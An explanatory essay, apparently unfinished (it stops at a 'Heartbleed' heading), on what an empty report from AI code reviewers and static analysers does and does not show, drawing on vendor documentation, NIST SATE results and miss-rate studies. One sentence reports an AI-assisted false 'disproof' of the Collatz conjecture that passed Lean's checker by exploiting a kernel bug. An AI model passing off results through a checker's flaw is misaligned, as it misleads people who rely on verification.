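# What a clean verdict from an automated code reviewer warrants

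## Automated code review and the report of no issues

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it takes effect. On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, the author submits a proposed set of changes as a pull request before anyone merges them into the project. Reviewers read the changed lines, comment on them, and either approve the change or ask for corrections.

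Software has done some of this reading for decades. Static analysers, such as lint from the 1970s, use fixed rules to look for flaws in source code without running it. AI reviewers, which are much newer, are language models that review a code change and report problems, usually with tools for reading the repository (the project's full store of files). GitHub reported in a March 2026 post, *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, that its own AI reviewer, Copilot code review, accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every internal pull request.

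A finding is a problem that the reviewer reports, with its location and an explanation. Often the reviewer has no findings, and it posts an empty report or approves the change. Either output is a clean verdict. The people waiting to merge generally take it as good news, but how good the news is depends on facts the verdict doesn't include.

### A pull request with a missing check

Suppose a company runs an online invoicing service for small firms. (The case is invented, though the flaw is a common one.) A developer adds a button that lets a customer download an invoice as a PDF. Behind the button is a new route, meaning a web address that the program answers:

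```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>/pdf")
@login_required
def invoice_pdf(invoice_id):
    invoice = db.session.get(Invoice, invoice_id)
    return render_pdf(invoice)
```

The second line rejects anyone who has not signed in. The fourth fetches the invoice whose number is in the web address, and the fifth sends it back as a PDF. No line checks that the invoice belongs to the firm of the person requesting it. A customer looking at invoice 5012 can change the number in the address bar to 5013 and read another firm's invoice. Nothing crashes when this happens, and the developer's tests pass because they sign in as the invoice's owner.

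The static analyser runs first. One of its rules checks for text from a web address that ends up inside a database command, a well-known way to attack a website. The route is safe from this attack because the web framework accepts only a whole number and the database library keeps that number separate from the command. The analyser's other rules, such as those for passwords left in the code, don't match anything either. It has no rule about who may see an invoice. Its report is empty, so the change is clean on first pass, meaning that the reviewer reported nothing the first time it checked the change.

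The AI reviewer runs next. Anthropic's *Code Review* documents one such product. Several agents (copies of a model, each with its own task) read the changed lines and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step checks the candidate problems against how the code actually behaves and discards the false ones. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining problems by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. Suppose such a reviewer posts one comment on the invoice route, saying that the fifth line will fail if someone requests an invoice number that does not exist. The comment is correct, so the developer adds two lines to handle the case and pushes a new commit (a saved set of edits). The reviewer runs again and posts nothing. The change is now clean after revision, meaning that the reviewer reports nothing once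 the author has fixed or dismissed its earlier findings.

A colleague is the last to review the pull request. She sees a green mark from the analyser, one AI comment with its thread closed, and a handful of lines of code. The AI comment was about the line next to the flaw, so that spot looks as if it has already been checked carefully. She checks that the button works, approves the change, and merges it, and the flaw goes live. Perhaps she would have read more slowly without the two clean verdicts. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of doing one's own checking.

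None of the three reviewers did anything odd here, but what each had been told to look for mattered a good deal. Anthropic and OpenAI both let a team add review rules in a file in the repository, and both publish samples. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* includes a sample rule to verify that an authentication check wraps every route. The invoice route passes, since the customer has to sign in. One of Anthropic's sample rules is that database queries must be "scoped to the caller's tenant", a tenant being one customer organisation among the many that share a service. The invoice route breaks that rule. Two teams with the same AI reviewer and the same five lines could therefore get different verdicts, depending on which sample they had copied.

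### Counting what a reviewer finds and misses

Measuring how good a reviewer is requires knowing the right answers in advance. Suppose a team carefully studies 200 past changes and establishes that 20 of them contained one flaw each. It then runs the reviewer on all 200. The counts below are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Reviewer reports a flaw | Reviewer reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
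| Change contains a flaw | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Change contains no flaw | 6 | 174 | 180 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

Recall is the share of the flaws present that the reviewer finds: 12 of 20, or 60%. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are real problems: 12 of 18, or about 67%. The other six findings are false positives, reports of a problem where there is none. (The table assumes that each of the 12 reports names the actual flaw. A reviewer that comments on something else in a flawed change, as happened with the invoice route, has still missed it.)

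People who have a clean verdict usually want to know how many of the changes with clean verdicts are flawed anyway, which none of these numbers measures. In the table, it is 8 of 182, or about 4%. This figure is easy to confuse with the miss rate because both count the same eight changes. But the 4% depends heavily on the base rate, the share of changes that were flawed to begin with, so a team whose developers make more mistakes would get a worse figure from the same tool. The likelihood ratio links the miss rate to this figure. It is the probability of a clean verdict on flawed code divided by the probability of one on code without the flaw.

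Precision and recall trade off against each other. A reviewer that reports only what it can nearly prove will be right whenever it comments, but it will leave many more flaws unreported than one that reports every faint suspicion. Vendors have openly favored precision. OpenAI wrote that it had accepted "modestly reduced recall" for its reviewer in exchange for findings that developers would trust, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool. According to OpenAI, its coding agent Codex flags only problems of the two highest priorities, P0 and P1, on GitHub. Code that gets an empty Codex report there may still contain any number of lesser problems, including ones the model detected.

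GitHub takes the same approach, under the motto "Silence is better than noise". In a March 2026 post, it reported that Copilot code review made actionable comments in 71% of its reviews and posted nothing in the other 29%. Clean verdicts are therefore common, but the 29% figure doesn't show how often they were right. It would be the same whether nearly all of those changes were sound or many had flaws like the one in the invoice route. On live pull requests, GitHub tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to comments and whether developers resolve flagged issues before merging. Both measures depend on a comment, so neither can reveal a flaw that drew none. GitHub also tests the reviewer internally against known code issues, which could yield a miss rate, but the post doesn't give one.

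### Outputs that pass for clean

So far, "clean" has meant that a reviewer examined the change and reported nothing. On a pull request page, several other situations look much the same.

The time and effort behind a report of no issues can vary. GitHub says a Copilot review usually takes less than thirty seconds, while Anthropic says its own takes twenty minutes on average. Copilot has three levels of effort, Lite, Balanced and Max. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), an update of 17 November, introduced a setting called Adaptive that chooses among them based on the complexity and risk of each pull request. GitHub says Lite may be enough for a documentation update, while a change to authentication logic deserves Max. Adaptive could plausibly choose either level for a five-line download button. The page shows which level Copilot used. The wording of a report can also mislead. One of Anthropic's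 sample rules has the summary open with "No blocking issues" when every finding is minor, so a hurried reader may think the review found nothing.

Sometimes the review never happened, or covered only part of the change. When Anthropic's reviewer hits an internal error or runs out of time, it posts no findings and does not retry automatically, though the title of its entry on the page mentions the error or timeout. Once an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap, the product skips the review and leaves a comment saying so. Copilot retries a failed review once. Administrators can also exclude files from Copilot, which means GitHub does not review them. Since GitHub's 6 November update, *Copilot code review* (2026), the overview comment has listed these files under "Files not reviewed", with the reasons. If the file with the invoice route were on that list, the absence of comments on it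 would carry no information.

Code can meet a project's requirements for merging even if a required check was skipped. GitHub lets a project require certain status checks before anyone can merge. These checks are automatic tests and scans that report a result for each commit. GitHub counts three results as satisfying the requirement: success, skipped and neutral. GitHub's *Status checks* adds that a job skipped because of a condition in the project's own configuration reports "Success" and does not block the merge, even if the check is required. CircleCI, a company that runs such jobs for other firms, had planned to do the same but decided against it. Its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* says the company chose to send GitHub no result for a skipped job, so that required checks "must actually run and pass".

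The neutral result matters most for AI reviewers. Anthropic's reviewer always finishes with it so that it never blocks a merge. Because GitHub accepts a neutral result as passing a required check, a team that requires this review will have merges allowed when the reviewer finds nothing, when it crashes, and when it finds a serious bug. Anthropic explains how a team can block merges by having its own scripts read the counts of findings from the output. Other checks block a merge only past a threshold. A project that uses GitHub's code quality checks sets a required standard, and GitHub blocks the merge when new findings fall short of it, so a pass may mean that there were findings but the standard allowed them.

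A pull request may also have no open comments because earlier ones were closed. Since September 2026, Copilot has closed its own comments when it looks again and judges that a later commit deals with them. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) introduced this change so that the open comments show only what still needs attention. People can also close comments and give a reason: "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". The absence of open comments may therefore mean that the author fixed the problems or that the author wrongly dismissed them. On later reviews of the same pull request, GitHub also collapses, and then hides, findings unrelated to the latest changes. This spares authors new, unrelated comments each time they fix something, but it may also hide a flaw that the reviewer first notices on its second reading, in code that the latest commit didn't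 change.

According to GitHub's instructions, Copilot reviews new commits only if someone asks or the project has turned on automatic re-review. If the invoicing team had left that setting off and nobody had asked for another review, nothing would have examined the fix for the missing invoices.

### From comment to approval

For most of its short history, an AI reviewer's clean verdict had no formal weight. Copilot left a "Comment" review, which did not count toward the approvals a project requires before merging, so a person still had to approve. That is still the default, but administrators have been able to change it since 1 September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* distinguishes two outputs. Every Copilot review now includes an approval assessment of whether the change is ready, which has no effect on merging. Where administrators allow it, Copilot can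 also submit an approval, which counts toward the required number as a colleague's would.

The feature is in public preview and off by default, and an enterprise or organisation can block it for all its projects. A project's administrators can limit it to certain file paths, so that Copilot can approve changes to the help pages, for example, but not to the invoice code. If the author pushes new commits after the approval, GitHub withdraws it, as it would a human reviewer's. These limits control where the approval counts and for how long, but they don't make it more accurate. If a project requires one approval and lets Copilot give it, the colleague who might have caught the invoice flaw does not have to review the change.

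Anyone who merges code because of a clean verdict is inferring something about the code from it. The inference may be narrow, such as that no rule of the analyser matched or that the route will not crash when an invoice is missing, or it may be the broad one the invoicing company needs, that no customer can read another's invoices. A few analysers are sound, which means that under stated assumptions they never miss a flaw of the class they check, so a clean verdict from one can justify near certainty about that class. Most reviewers have no such guarantee, and it is an empirical question which beliefs about the code their clean verdicts justify, for which kinds of flaw, and how strongly.

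## What a clean verdict covers and leaves out

Sound analysers, whose clean verdicts can rule out a whole class of flaw, pay for that guarantee with false alarms. The reason is mathematical.

### Why a sound analyser raises false alarms

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result in 1953, now called Rice's theorem. No analyser can decide without error, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none does.

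An array is a numbered row of values in memory, and a program that reads beyond the end of one may crash or leak whatever data lies there. No analyser can always tell whether a program will do this. If one could, we could use it to check whether any program that uses no arrays eventually stops, by adding a last line that reads beyond the end of an array. The new program would reach that line exactly when the original program stops, so the analyser would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

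The theorem still allows an analyser that errs in one direction only. A sound analyser over-approximates, considering everything the program could do plus some things it never will. If this larger set contains no error of the kind being checked, neither does the program. If it does contain one, the analyser raises an alarm, which may be false. *Of compiler warnings discussions* (2013), from the makers of Frama-C, an open-source suite of analysers for C, points out that a sound tool "does not have to decide the Halting problem".

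Suppose the invoicing company has a C function that looks up a month's sales in an array called `totals`, which has 12 entries numbered 0 to 11:

```c
int total_for(int month) {
    if (month < 1)  month = 1;
    if (month > 12) month = 12;
    return totals[month - 1];
}
```

The analyser works out the range of values that `month` can have after each line, without running the code. At the start, `month` can be any whole number that fits in an `int`, typically from about minus two billion to plus two billion. After the second line it is at least 1, and after the third it is also at most 12. On the fourth line, `month - 1` is therefore between 0 and 11, and all of those are valid positions. The analyser reports nothing, and its empty report is a proof that covers about four billion possible inputs.

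Now suppose the developer replaces the fourth line with these two:

```c
    int left = 12 - month;
    return totals[month + left - 1];
```

The position is now always 11, so the code can't fail. But the analyser still raises an alarm, because it keeps a separate range for each variable and doesn't track the connection between them. It combines 1 to 12 for `month` with 0 to 11 for `left` and gets 0 to 22 for the position. More elaborate analyses track such connections but take longer to run, and by Rice's theorem each of them will still raise a false alarm on some other program.

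The proof about the original function covers only array bounds. If another part of the program requests month 0 by mistake, it gets January's total, and a bounds analyser need not warn because the read is within the array. A clean verdict from a sound analyser means that no run of the program contains a flaw of this class, provided that the language works the way the analyser models it, the machine and compiler match the analyser's settings, and any specification the user supplied describes what the user wants.

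### Testing the promise

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested makers' claims that their analysers are sound. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes the sixth round of NIST's Static Analysis Tool Exposition, which had a special track with three rules, the Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria. The makers must claim that the tool is sound. For at least one class of flaw and one test case, the tool must give a definite answer about at least 75% of the places where the flaw could occur. A single wrong answer disqualifies it. "No flaw here" counts as an answer, so if the makers promise that a tool warns about every flaw, each place without a warning also counts as an answer.

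The test programs came from Juliet, a collection of small artificial C programs with deliberate bugs in listed locations. Two tools passed. Astrée, a commercial analyser for safety-critical software, warned about all 18,954 flawed places the evaluators considered for it, and Frama-C warned about all 18,826 considered for it. The evaluators checked only that the warnings included every known flaw, so an analyser that flagged every line would also have passed. They couldn't calculate the 75% figure because they hadn't counted the places where a flaw might occur, though they believed both tools would reach it.

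The perfect scores came after a lot of work deciding which cases should count. The first comparison of a tool's output with the list of bugs almost always produced thousands of mismatches. Many turned out to be mistakes in the list, while others involved cases the tools don't cover. Astrée did not check whether programs handle the error codes that certain functions return, so the evaluators left those cases out. They also left out the cases with `gets()`, an unsafe C function for reading input, because the library they used with Frama-C didn't model it correctly. These exclusions are fair in a test of whether a tool works as claimed, but a user who doesn't know about them could take the lack of a warning about `gets()` as proof that the call is safe.

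Frama-C also stops following a program once it reaches an operation whose result the C standard leaves undefined, since anything could happen afterwards. In 114 test cases with two listed flaws each, it warned about the first and stopped there. So if there is a warning, the absence of others later in the program doesn't show that the later code is free of flaws, and the team has to fix the flaw and run the analyser again.

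The settings matter just as much. For example, the user has to specify whether an `int` takes up 32 or 64 bits on the target machine and how the compiler arranges data in memory. If these settings are wrong, the proof doesn't apply to that machine. Delaitre and colleagues needed three or four full days, with help from the tools' makers, to get the tools to report the errors they were interested in. NIST's *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, the page for the previous round, argues that a sound analyser is valuable even if it covers few classes of flaw, because users can rely on everything it reports.

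### Bugs in programs with proofs

Formal verification is more ambitious. Developers write a specification of what the program should do, and a tool checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with such proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. All three systems keep copies of data consistent across several servers, which is hard to program correctly.

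Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim layer, for example, treated each network read as a complete request, so the server crashed if only part of one had arrived.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The code did so anyway, but the researchers disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the result still passed verification. A payment system built on the altered version could have charged a customer twice and had a valid proof. (IronFleet's developers said they had known about this and did not consider it a bug. They added a comment to the code to make it clear.)

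The last three were in the tools, and one of them shows the risk of trusting a passing result. IronFleet's build program ran the verifier on each file but read its output only up to the line that gave the number of errors. If the prover, the component that does the reasoning, crashed, the message about the crash came after that line, so the build program missed it and passed any code, even code that asserted a falsehood. The prover did crash, because IronFleet's download combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries.

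In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no bug in how any of the three verified systems implemented its protocol, the rules by which the servers agree. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's reports from four unverified systems in real use, but they caution against comparing the totals because those systems are much larger and have far more users. The 16 bugs they did find were concentrated in a small amount of code at the edges of the proofs, where people could look for them. The researchers built a testing toolkit that focuses on those edges and detects 13 of the 16.

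In a more recent case that followed the same pattern, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved it correct in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte gives back the original. It doesn't cover a compressed file that an attacker has built by hand. The 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent tested the program with more than 105 million machine-generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a way to crash the part that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

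Even the proof checker can have bugs. A bug in the kernel of Lean, the core that checks proofs, could make it accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, exploited this bug. Lean's developers released a fix in July 2026, an hour after receiving a minimal example. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which made Lean display a bogus proof of that theorem as checked.

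### Analysers that miss flaws on purpose

Most static analysers are deliberately unsound. Livshits and colleagues (2015) wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that they knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that didn't deliberately make some unsound choices. The claims for Astrée and Frama-C conflict with this less than they seem to, because NIST's rules also admitted tools that were "mostly sound, with specific, well-identified unsound choices", a definition taken from Livshits and colleagues.

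*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010), written by the developers of the commercial analyser Coverity, explains that they aimed to find as many errors as possible, not to verify that there were none. False alarms were the main constraint. If more than about 30% of reports were false, people began to ignore the tool and then dismissed true reports as well, so the company typically chose to reduce false alarms rather than find more bugs. For years it also left out checks for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. The tool could find these errors without much difficulty, but many users couldn't follow the explanations. A clean verdict in those years gave no assurance that the code was free of concurrency errors.

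Other misses were unintentional. Bessey and colleagues call their fundamental law of bug finding "No Check = No Bug", and add that a tool can't check code it doesn't see. To see the code, Coverity had to observe each company's build process, the often improvised steps that turn source files into a working program. It also had to parse the files, which was difficult because real compilers accept a great deal that the C standard forbids. An unsound tool can skip whatever it can't parse. The person running it was often a build engineer for whom success meant that every tool finished without an error, so nobody had much reason to investigate the skipped files.

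The analyser can also miss flaws because of its own bugs. A mistake in Coverity's early research version made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. Such bugs can last a long time because a missed flaw produces no output for users to complain about, as they do about false alarms. One customer had fixed about half of the roughly 2,400 errors reported by Coverity 2.4 when it upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600. Some of the extra reports may have been false or about new code, but the manager asked how Coverity could have missed them the first time.

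Livshits and colleagues used the word "soundy" to distinguish tools that depart from soundness only in known places from tools that ignore it. A soundy analyser over-approximates most of a language but deliberately ignores a few features that would otherwise cause too many false alarms. The standard example is JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code. Because the text could be anything, a sound analyser would have to assume that `eval` might do anything. A soundy one may assume that it does nothing, unless it can work out the text in advance. Most large JavaScript programs use `eval` somewhere, so this exception applies to a lot of code.

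Livshits and colleagues also asked researchers to state such exceptions openly, but many don't. In *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) reviewed papers on 246 static analysers for security, published up to the end of 2024. They found no discussion of limitations in 147 of them and a proof of soundness in only eight. Someone who gets a clean verdict from one of these tools may have no document explaining what it skipped.

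### What an AI reviewer's clean verdict refers to

AI reviewers don't come with a stated list of the flaws they check for. A team can add its own review rules, but telling a model to look for a flaw doesn't guarantee that it will find it. Because an AI reviewer isn't limited to a fixed list, it may notice that the invoice route never checks who owns the invoice, even if no rule covers this. But when it posts no comments, nobody can tell which problems it considered and ruled out.

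The verdict can also change from one run to the next. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, and an AI reviewer that selects which files to open adds more variation. If a reviewer would catch the missing ownership check in six runs out of ten, the pull request gets a clean verdict in the other four, and the team normally sees only one run. By contrast, Coverity's customers wanted the same results every time, even after changing their code, so the company ruled out randomness in the analysis and tried to keep changes in the reported bugs below 5% per release.

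A clean verdict after revision is harder to interpret because the reviewer's findings vary from run to run. A finding may disappear because the author fixed the problem or because the reviewer missed it the second time. A team that reruns the reviewer until it gets a clean verdict learns very little from the last run.

A clean verdict also depends on what the model was asked to do. According to Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026), leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when engineers asked for formal proofs about the code. If that holds more widely, a clean verdict can come from a model that would have found the flaw if given a different request.

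Whichever tool a team uses, a clean verdict can leave things out without any sign of it on the pull request page. For the invoicing company, these might include:

- Unchanged code outside the diff, which is the set of lines that a pull request adds or removes. Suppose thirty routes rely on a shared function to check who owns an invoice, and a developer removes the check because one new screen does its own. The function still works, but the thirty routes are now open, and none of them is in the diff. An AI reviewer with access to the repository could look at them, but it might not.
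- Business rules that nobody wrote down. Perhaps a firm's outside accountant may read its invoices only until the contract ends. Without that rule, code that lets a former accountant in looks perfectly reasonable.
- Behaviour that appears only when the program runs. An invoice with 40,000 lines might take longer to turn into a PDF than the server allows, or the live server might have a setting that isn't in the repository.
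- Dependencies, the outside libraries that a program uses. The invoice route relies on other people's code to produce the PDF, and a flaw in that code won't show up in any line the developer wrote.

Static analysers have similar gaps. Hermann and colleagues collected reported limitations and found that 21 papers mentioned features that take effect only at run time, eight mentioned programs that do several things at once, and five mentioned native code, which is already in machine form. A sound analyser can't supply a missing business rule either. Its advantage is that its assumptions about the other gaps should be written down, so a team can compare them with its own system.

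### Evidence without a guarantee

A strict reader might object that only a sound analyser's clean verdict is worth anything, because other reviewers can miss problems. A script that posted "no issues" on every pull request without opening it would produce the same words.

In the invented counts given earlier, 10% of all changes were flawed. The script clears every change, so 10% of the changes it clears are flawed, and its verdict gives the team no information. Only about 4% of the changes the reviewer cleared were flawed, because it cleared flawed changes less often than sound ones. The reviewer's clean verdict is therefore statistical evidence that a change is sound, but not a guarantee, much like a negative result on a medical test that sometimes misses the disease.

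There is also direct evidence that an analyser can give up soundness and miss few errors as a result. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz studied Clousot, a commercial analyser for Microsoft's .NET platform. They listed its deliberate shortcuts, such as assuming that a sum never grows too large for the space reserved for it. They then added checks to code from six open-source projects and ran the projects' own tests to record when the assumption behind a shortcut failed. Clousot had analysed 33% of the methods (the named blocks of code that make up a program) soundly. Of the rest, between 2% and 26% broke an assumption. The researchers inspected those methods by hand and found no error that Clousot had missed as a result.

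That is encouraging, but it covers only the situations that the projects' tests created. It also counts only the misses that come from shortcuts, so it would leave out a flaw that the analyser has no check for, like the one in the invoice route.

The objection is right about a reviewer whose miss rate nobody has measured, because a team can't tell whether its reviewer is like the one in the example or closer to the script. Many tools are in this position. Of the papers that Hermann and colleagues reviewed, only 39 measured recall, while 182 showed only that the analyser could find some vulnerabilities. Even a measured miss rate applies only to the kind of flaw tested, so the invoicing company could learn nothing about missing ownership checks from a miss rate for array errors.

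## How often static analysers miss real flaws

Researchers can measure how often an analyser misses real flaws by testing it on bugs that users reported and developers then fixed. The project's repository keeps the code from before each fix, and running the analyser on that code shows whether it would have warned about the bug before users reported it.

It is hard to decide which warnings are about the flaw. An analyser may produce thousands of warnings on a large program, and some will be close to a flaw by chance. Each study therefore sets a rule for what counts as a hit, and the result depends on that rule more than it should.

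### What counts as a hit

In *To what extent could we detect field defects?*, Thung, Lucia and colleagues (2014) studied 200 user-reported defects in three open-source Java programs: 28 in the search library Lucene, 20 in the JavaScript engine Rhino, and 152 in AspectJ, an extension of the Java language. They identified the faulty lines by hand and ran five free analysers on the version before each fix. They counted a defect as at least partly captured if a tool's warnings covered any of its faulty lines. By this measure, the five tools together missed 36% of the defects in Lucene, 5% in Rhino and under 1% in AspectJ.

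The last two figures are less impressive than they look because the tools flagged so much code. In Rhino they flagged about 52,000 of 75,500 lines on average, or 69% of the program. Some warnings from one tool, FindBugs, covered an entire class, a unit of Java code that can run to hundreds of lines. To test how much of the result was due to chance, Thung and colleagues built versions of the tools that flagged the same number of lines at random. On Lucene, the random version of an analyser called PMD almost always fully captured at least as many defects as PMD itself.

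The researchers then checked whether the warnings on 78 single-line defects described the actual problem. PMD had flagged 77 of the 78 lines, but only one of its warnings described the defect. FindBugs had flagged 50 lines and described the defect in 6 cases. PMD's miss rate is therefore 1% if any warning on the faulty line counts as a detection, but 99% if the warning must describe the defect. The 99% figure is the useful one, because a warning that a method is too long won't help anyone notice a `==` that should be `!=`, which was one of the Lucene defects.

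Results also depend on which defects a study includes. Thung and colleagues kept only the 200 of 439 defects whose faulty lines they could identify with confidence. One of the defects they dropped was fixed by inserting a new `if` block, which left it unclear which existing lines had been wrong. The flaw in the invoice route is similar, because its fix would add an ownership check and could leave every existing line unchanged. A study that includes only defects with identifiable faulty lines may therefore leave out many missing checks.

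In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three widely used static analysers on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects. They picked out the warnings that might match a bug and checked each one by hand. The tools missed 95.5% of the bugs.

Static analysers also miss bugs that take only a small change to fix. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) tested SpotBugs, the successor to FindBugs, on bugs that developers had fixed by changing one statement. With every check turned on, SpotBugs produced more than 200 million warnings but missed about 88% of the bugs, even though any warning on the right line counted as a hit. A bug with a short fix can be hard to recognise if the reader has to know what the line was for. For example, *A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java* (2023) describes a mathematics library that sometimes calculated the rank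 of a matrix incorrectly because it had put columns in the wrong order. No general rule about Java code would catch that. The study examined 30 bugs and classed 19 as depending on knowledge of a specific domain.

### Vulnerabilities in C programs

These Java studies mostly concern ordinary bugs, but many analysers concentrate on security. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) tested six C analysers on 192 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 27 open-source programs totalling 1.15 million lines of code. Five were free, and the sixth was a commercial product the researchers did not name.

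Lipp and colleagues needed a rule for deciding when an analyser had detected a flaw, and it could be neither too strict nor too loose. Requiring a warning on the exact line of the mistake would have been too strict. In the XML library Libxml2, for example, a function measures a text to reserve memory for a copy. If the text is enormous, the calculated size can wrap round to a small number, so the function reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. None of the six analysers flagged the line that calculates the size, which is where the mistake is. Three of them flagged later lines that reserve the memory or copy the text, where the damage would occur, and a developer who followed up those warnings might well find the mistake. Lipp and colleagues therefore matched warnings to whole functions and reported results under four rules.

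| What counts as a hit | Missed by the best single tool | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| A warning in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| A warning in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| A warning of the right class in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
| A warning of the right class in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

All four single-tool figures are for the commercial analyser, and the other five tools missed more under every rule. For CodeQL, the researchers counted every vulnerability in a group of 19 programs as a miss because it produced no output on them after more than two weeks of running. Combining tools helped because some of the weaker ones caught flaws that the stronger ones missed. However, the combination also flagged an additional 15% of all the functions in the programs, and nearly all of those extra functions had no known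 vulnerability.

The tools were best at finding memory errors and failures to handle exceptional conditions. In two smaller classes, which include endless loops and unchecked input, the six tools together found two of the 19 vulnerabilities when the warning had to be of the right class.

The complexity of a flaw matters at least as much. The classic track of NIST's SATE VI exercise, which was separate from the track for sound analysers, included 75 bugs in an old version of Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Delaitre and colleagues rated each bug by how hard it should be to find without running the code. Simple bugs typically lie within one function, bugs that span several functions rate as medium or higher, and extreme bugs are those they considered undecidable. Three of the eleven tools found none of the bugs. The best tool in each category missed 31% of the 16 simple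 bugs, 82% of the 33 medium ones, 86% of the 14 complex ones and 92% of the 12 extreme ones.

Delaitre and colleagues checked for lucky hits by also running each tool on the repaired program. If a warning remained after the fix, the tool had probably reacted to something other than the bug. Among the tools that found anything, average recall was 16%, and it fell only to 14% when such warnings were discounted, so most of the hits were genuine.

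### Why artificial bugs are easier to find

Of the 75 Wireshark bugs, 49 were real and the organisers had added the other 26. One tool found eight of the added bugs and none of the real ones. Another found 11 added bugs and one real one. Average recall, excluding tools that found none, was 29% on the added bugs and 9% on the real ones.

This happened even though the organisers had tried to make their bugs realistic and nine of the 26 turned out to be almost impossible to detect by static analysis. Analysers score much better on test suites made up entirely of small artificial programs. Lipp and colleagues note that many evaluations on such suites report detection rates of around 80%, and that Meta's analyser Infer averaged 79% on four categories of the Juliet programs. On their own set of real vulnerabilities, Infer was one of the three weakest tools.

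An artificial bug is usually a small change to a single instruction, such as a loop that runs one step too far. The program around it is short, and the information the analyser needs (the array's size, the index and the faulty access) is close by. In a real program, one file might set the size, a second store it in a larger structure, and a third use it. The analyser has to follow the value through every step, and if it fails at any of them, it will usually report nothing. People who add bugs also choose places where a bug will fit, and tend to reuse a few patterns. In another SATE VI program, the database engine SQLite, many of the 30 added bugs depended on the same variable, whose value never changed and which no attacker could have controlled.

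Researchers keep using artificial bugs because real ones are scarce. Delaitre and colleagues explain that a good test needs realistic code, certainty about where the bugs are, and enough bugs for statistics, and that any one program has too few catalogued vulnerabilities. A team that plants bugs to test its own reviewer faces the same shortage, and its results will probably overstate how well the reviewer finds real bugs.

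Collections of real flaws are biased as well. If the developers ran an analyser before each release, they fixed whatever it caught, and those flaws never reached the bug tracker. The analyser would then look worse on the collection than on a new pull request. But a collection contains only flaws that somebody eventually found, and undiscovered flaws are presumably harder to detect, so leaving them out would make the analyser look better. It isn't clear how far these two biases cancel out.

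### Fuzzers and analysers find different flaws

Many projects also use fuzzers, which run the software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) compared 13 fuzzers and five free analysers on the same 112 real bugs in seven C and C++ programs. Each fuzzer ran ten times on each program, for 48 hours each time.

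They first matched the analysers' warnings to the bugs automatically, accepting any warning of a similar type in the right function. By this count, the analysers found 40 bugs and the fuzzers 43, with only ten found by both. Neither kind of tool found the remaining 39.

Two of the researchers then read all 424 analyser reports in the functions that contained the bugs, checking whether each described the bug closely enough for a code reviewer to identify it. Only 35 did, and those covered 12 bugs. Counting only these bugs as found raised the analysers' combined miss rate from 64% to 89%. Lipp and colleagues had also matched warnings to bugs automatically, by function and class, so their lower miss rates might rise if someone read the warnings carefully.

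With the corrected count, the 18 tools together found at most 55 of the 112 bugs and missed at least 57. The overlap between fuzzers and analysers is small because they fail for different reasons. A fuzzer misses bugs in code that its inputs never reach, and bugs that cause no misbehaviour it can detect while the program runs. One bug in PHP, a language for building websites, appears only on 32-bit machines, so no fuzzer could have triggered it on the 64-bit test machines. An analyser can check code that nobody has run, but it often fails to work out what that code would do. A clean result from both is better evidence than a clean result from either alone, at least for memory errors in C.

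The five analysers in this study produced about 44,000 reports in total, because Hassler and colleagues had switched on every security check. Lipp and colleagues enabled every relevant check that their tools supported, and Thung and colleagues enabled nearly all the rules in theirs. The published miss rates therefore mostly describe analysers with all or nearly all of their relevant checks switched on. Few teams would tolerate so many reports on every pull request, and a team that turns off some of the checks will probably miss more flaws.

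### Heartbleed

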